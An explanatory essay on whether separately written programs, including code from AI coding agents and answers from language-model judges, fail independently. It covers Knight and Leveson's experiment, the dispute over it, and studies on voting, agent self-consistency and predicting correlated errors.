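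In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how likely such errors were. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted program.

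The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the chance of this on any one input would be

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that the programs' individual failure rates imply about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. The real number was ten times as high.

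One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on the same input 0.3 times on average, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

Several students made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

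### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process too casual. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, the researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

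Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed together, even though different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also pointed out that their own programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

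The most persuasive evidence came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which the hypothesis that the programs fail independently was again rejected. John Kelly, one of the critics, co-authored the published study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

Knight and Leveson were right that separately written programs do not fail independently. They objected to engineers claiming extreme reliability by assuming independence, but they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. In their own data, a vote among three programs failed on only 0.004% of inputs on average.

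That assumption may be impossible to test where it matters most, in software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify it for such software. US aviation rules, for example, allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours, and a single computer would take 114,000 years to run that long.

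### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs.

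Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle can be much too large. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), its radius is 5.05, but a circle of radius 1 can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

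Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures.

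Voting also did little about the shared fault, though it removed the rare individual errors. The published averages imply that the groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs each, and none failed on more than 419. An alarm would do better than a vote when two programs share a fault and the third does not, because the third program's different output would still trigger it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit on a wider range of tasks. They collected programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible gain.

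### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

An operator can also run one agent several times and compare the results. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents built on four models on 200 questions that required searching several documents, and ran each agent ten times per question. Mehta called an agent consistent on a question if its runs contained at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they contained at least four. Depending on the model, agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they were consistent, and 41% to 65% of the time where they were inconsistent.

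Consistency was a much weaker sign of a correct answer on the 36 hardest questions. Counting each model on each question as one case, the agents were consistent in 61 cases, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of these wrong. About 30% of the 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key said "Pasek & Paul". That figure is approximate because only one person judged the errors. Without the scoring errors, about 36 of the 61 cases (59%) were wrong.

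Even this figure needs some care, because Mehta defined a hard question as one that the models got right less than 40% of the time, which guaranteed a high error rate. With more lenient scoring, consistent agents were still 9 to 16 points more accurate than inconsistent ones on these questions. Consistency was therefore still a useful signal, although it was a poor reason to trust an answer to a hard question.

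Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by only about one point.

### Predicting which models will fail together

Ideally, developers could choose models that make different mistakes before seeing them fail. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from patterns in ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the responses using file compression. For two texts x and y, the distance is

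(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the size of the compressed text and xy is the two texts joined together. If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the joined text to 700, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If the texts had no patterns in common, the joined text would take about 900 bytes and the distance would be 1.

Two texts can also seem similar just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could explain. The remaining distance reflected the order of the text.

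Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks tested. The average rank correlation between writing distance and shared errors was −0.216 after accounting for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. The relationship is modest, and the uncertainty range included zero on six of the ten benchmarks. Still, a chance-adjusted score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the closest writing to 0.086 among the most distant. Differences in meaning alone had almost no effect.

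The method is attractive because it needs neither correct answers nor access to the models' internals. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen this way makes fewer mistakes or gives better warnings.

### Making components more independent

Kim and colleagues' regression gives only modest support to the usual advice, which is to combine models from different developers in the hope that different training data will lead to different errors. This may be because developers train on much of the same public text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found even less benefit among the most capable judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models.

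Pairing one of these judges with an open-weight model reduced the correlation to 0.07. The open-weight models were less accurate, so adding them did not always improve a majority vote. They may be more useful for raising alarms, where a less accurate second judge can still help, as long as the operator can tolerate the false alarms.

Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the prompt had almost no effect on whether programs failed together, and that varying the programming language had only a small effect. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had reached a similar conclusion about minor changes to the conditions in which people write software.

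Giving components different evidence is more promising. When Pitre and colleagues gave debating agents a retriever, the share of failed debates roughly halved on two sets of questions. This suggests that documents can correct a team's errors, although it does not measure how often the agents shared those errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also recommends basing answers on sources rather than on consensus. Sources do not help if every component reads the same outdated page.

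Tools can expose an error that all the models share, as the security checks did in Bai and colleagues' study of code repair. But the tools have to run even when the models agree. ExComm uses its tools only to settle conflicts, so it would never check a false belief that all its agents shared. Checking a random sample of the agreed claims as well would be safer.

Formal checkers use mathematical proof to test whether a program meets its specification. Such a check could in principle have caught the mistake about circles, because those programs violated the specification. It could not have resolved another problem that Ron and colleagues found, an ambiguous rule about comparing angles, because the programs could follow either reading. Engineers have to check the specification itself for faults of this kind. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two independent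 specifications in a formal language, compared them mathematically, and repaired the faults they found before anyone wrote the programs.

### Whether better models weaken the warning

Disagreement probably exposes a smaller share of errors as models improve, at least for answering questions and judging. On HELM, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In Mehta's study, inconsistency predicted failure less well for more accurate models. The AUROC fell from 0.775 for Gemini 3 Pro, the least accurate of the four, to 0.619 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate. Claude was also consistent in 61% of its errors, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B.

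In programming, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite. Stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker models tended to fail on the same tests. Even among judges, higher accuracy may not directly cause correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the most capable judges lost most of their accuracy advantage on a second set of comparisons, but their errors remained almost as strongly correlated.

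Better models can make the system safer even if the warning becomes weaker. In the earlier example of refundable tickets, two components each erred on 10% of tickets, and both erred on the same 5%. Comparing them exposed half of each one's errors and left 5.6% of the agreed answers wrong. If better models each err on 2% of tickets and both err on the same 1.5%, the comparison exposes only a quarter of each one's errors, but just 1.5% of the agreed answers are wrong.
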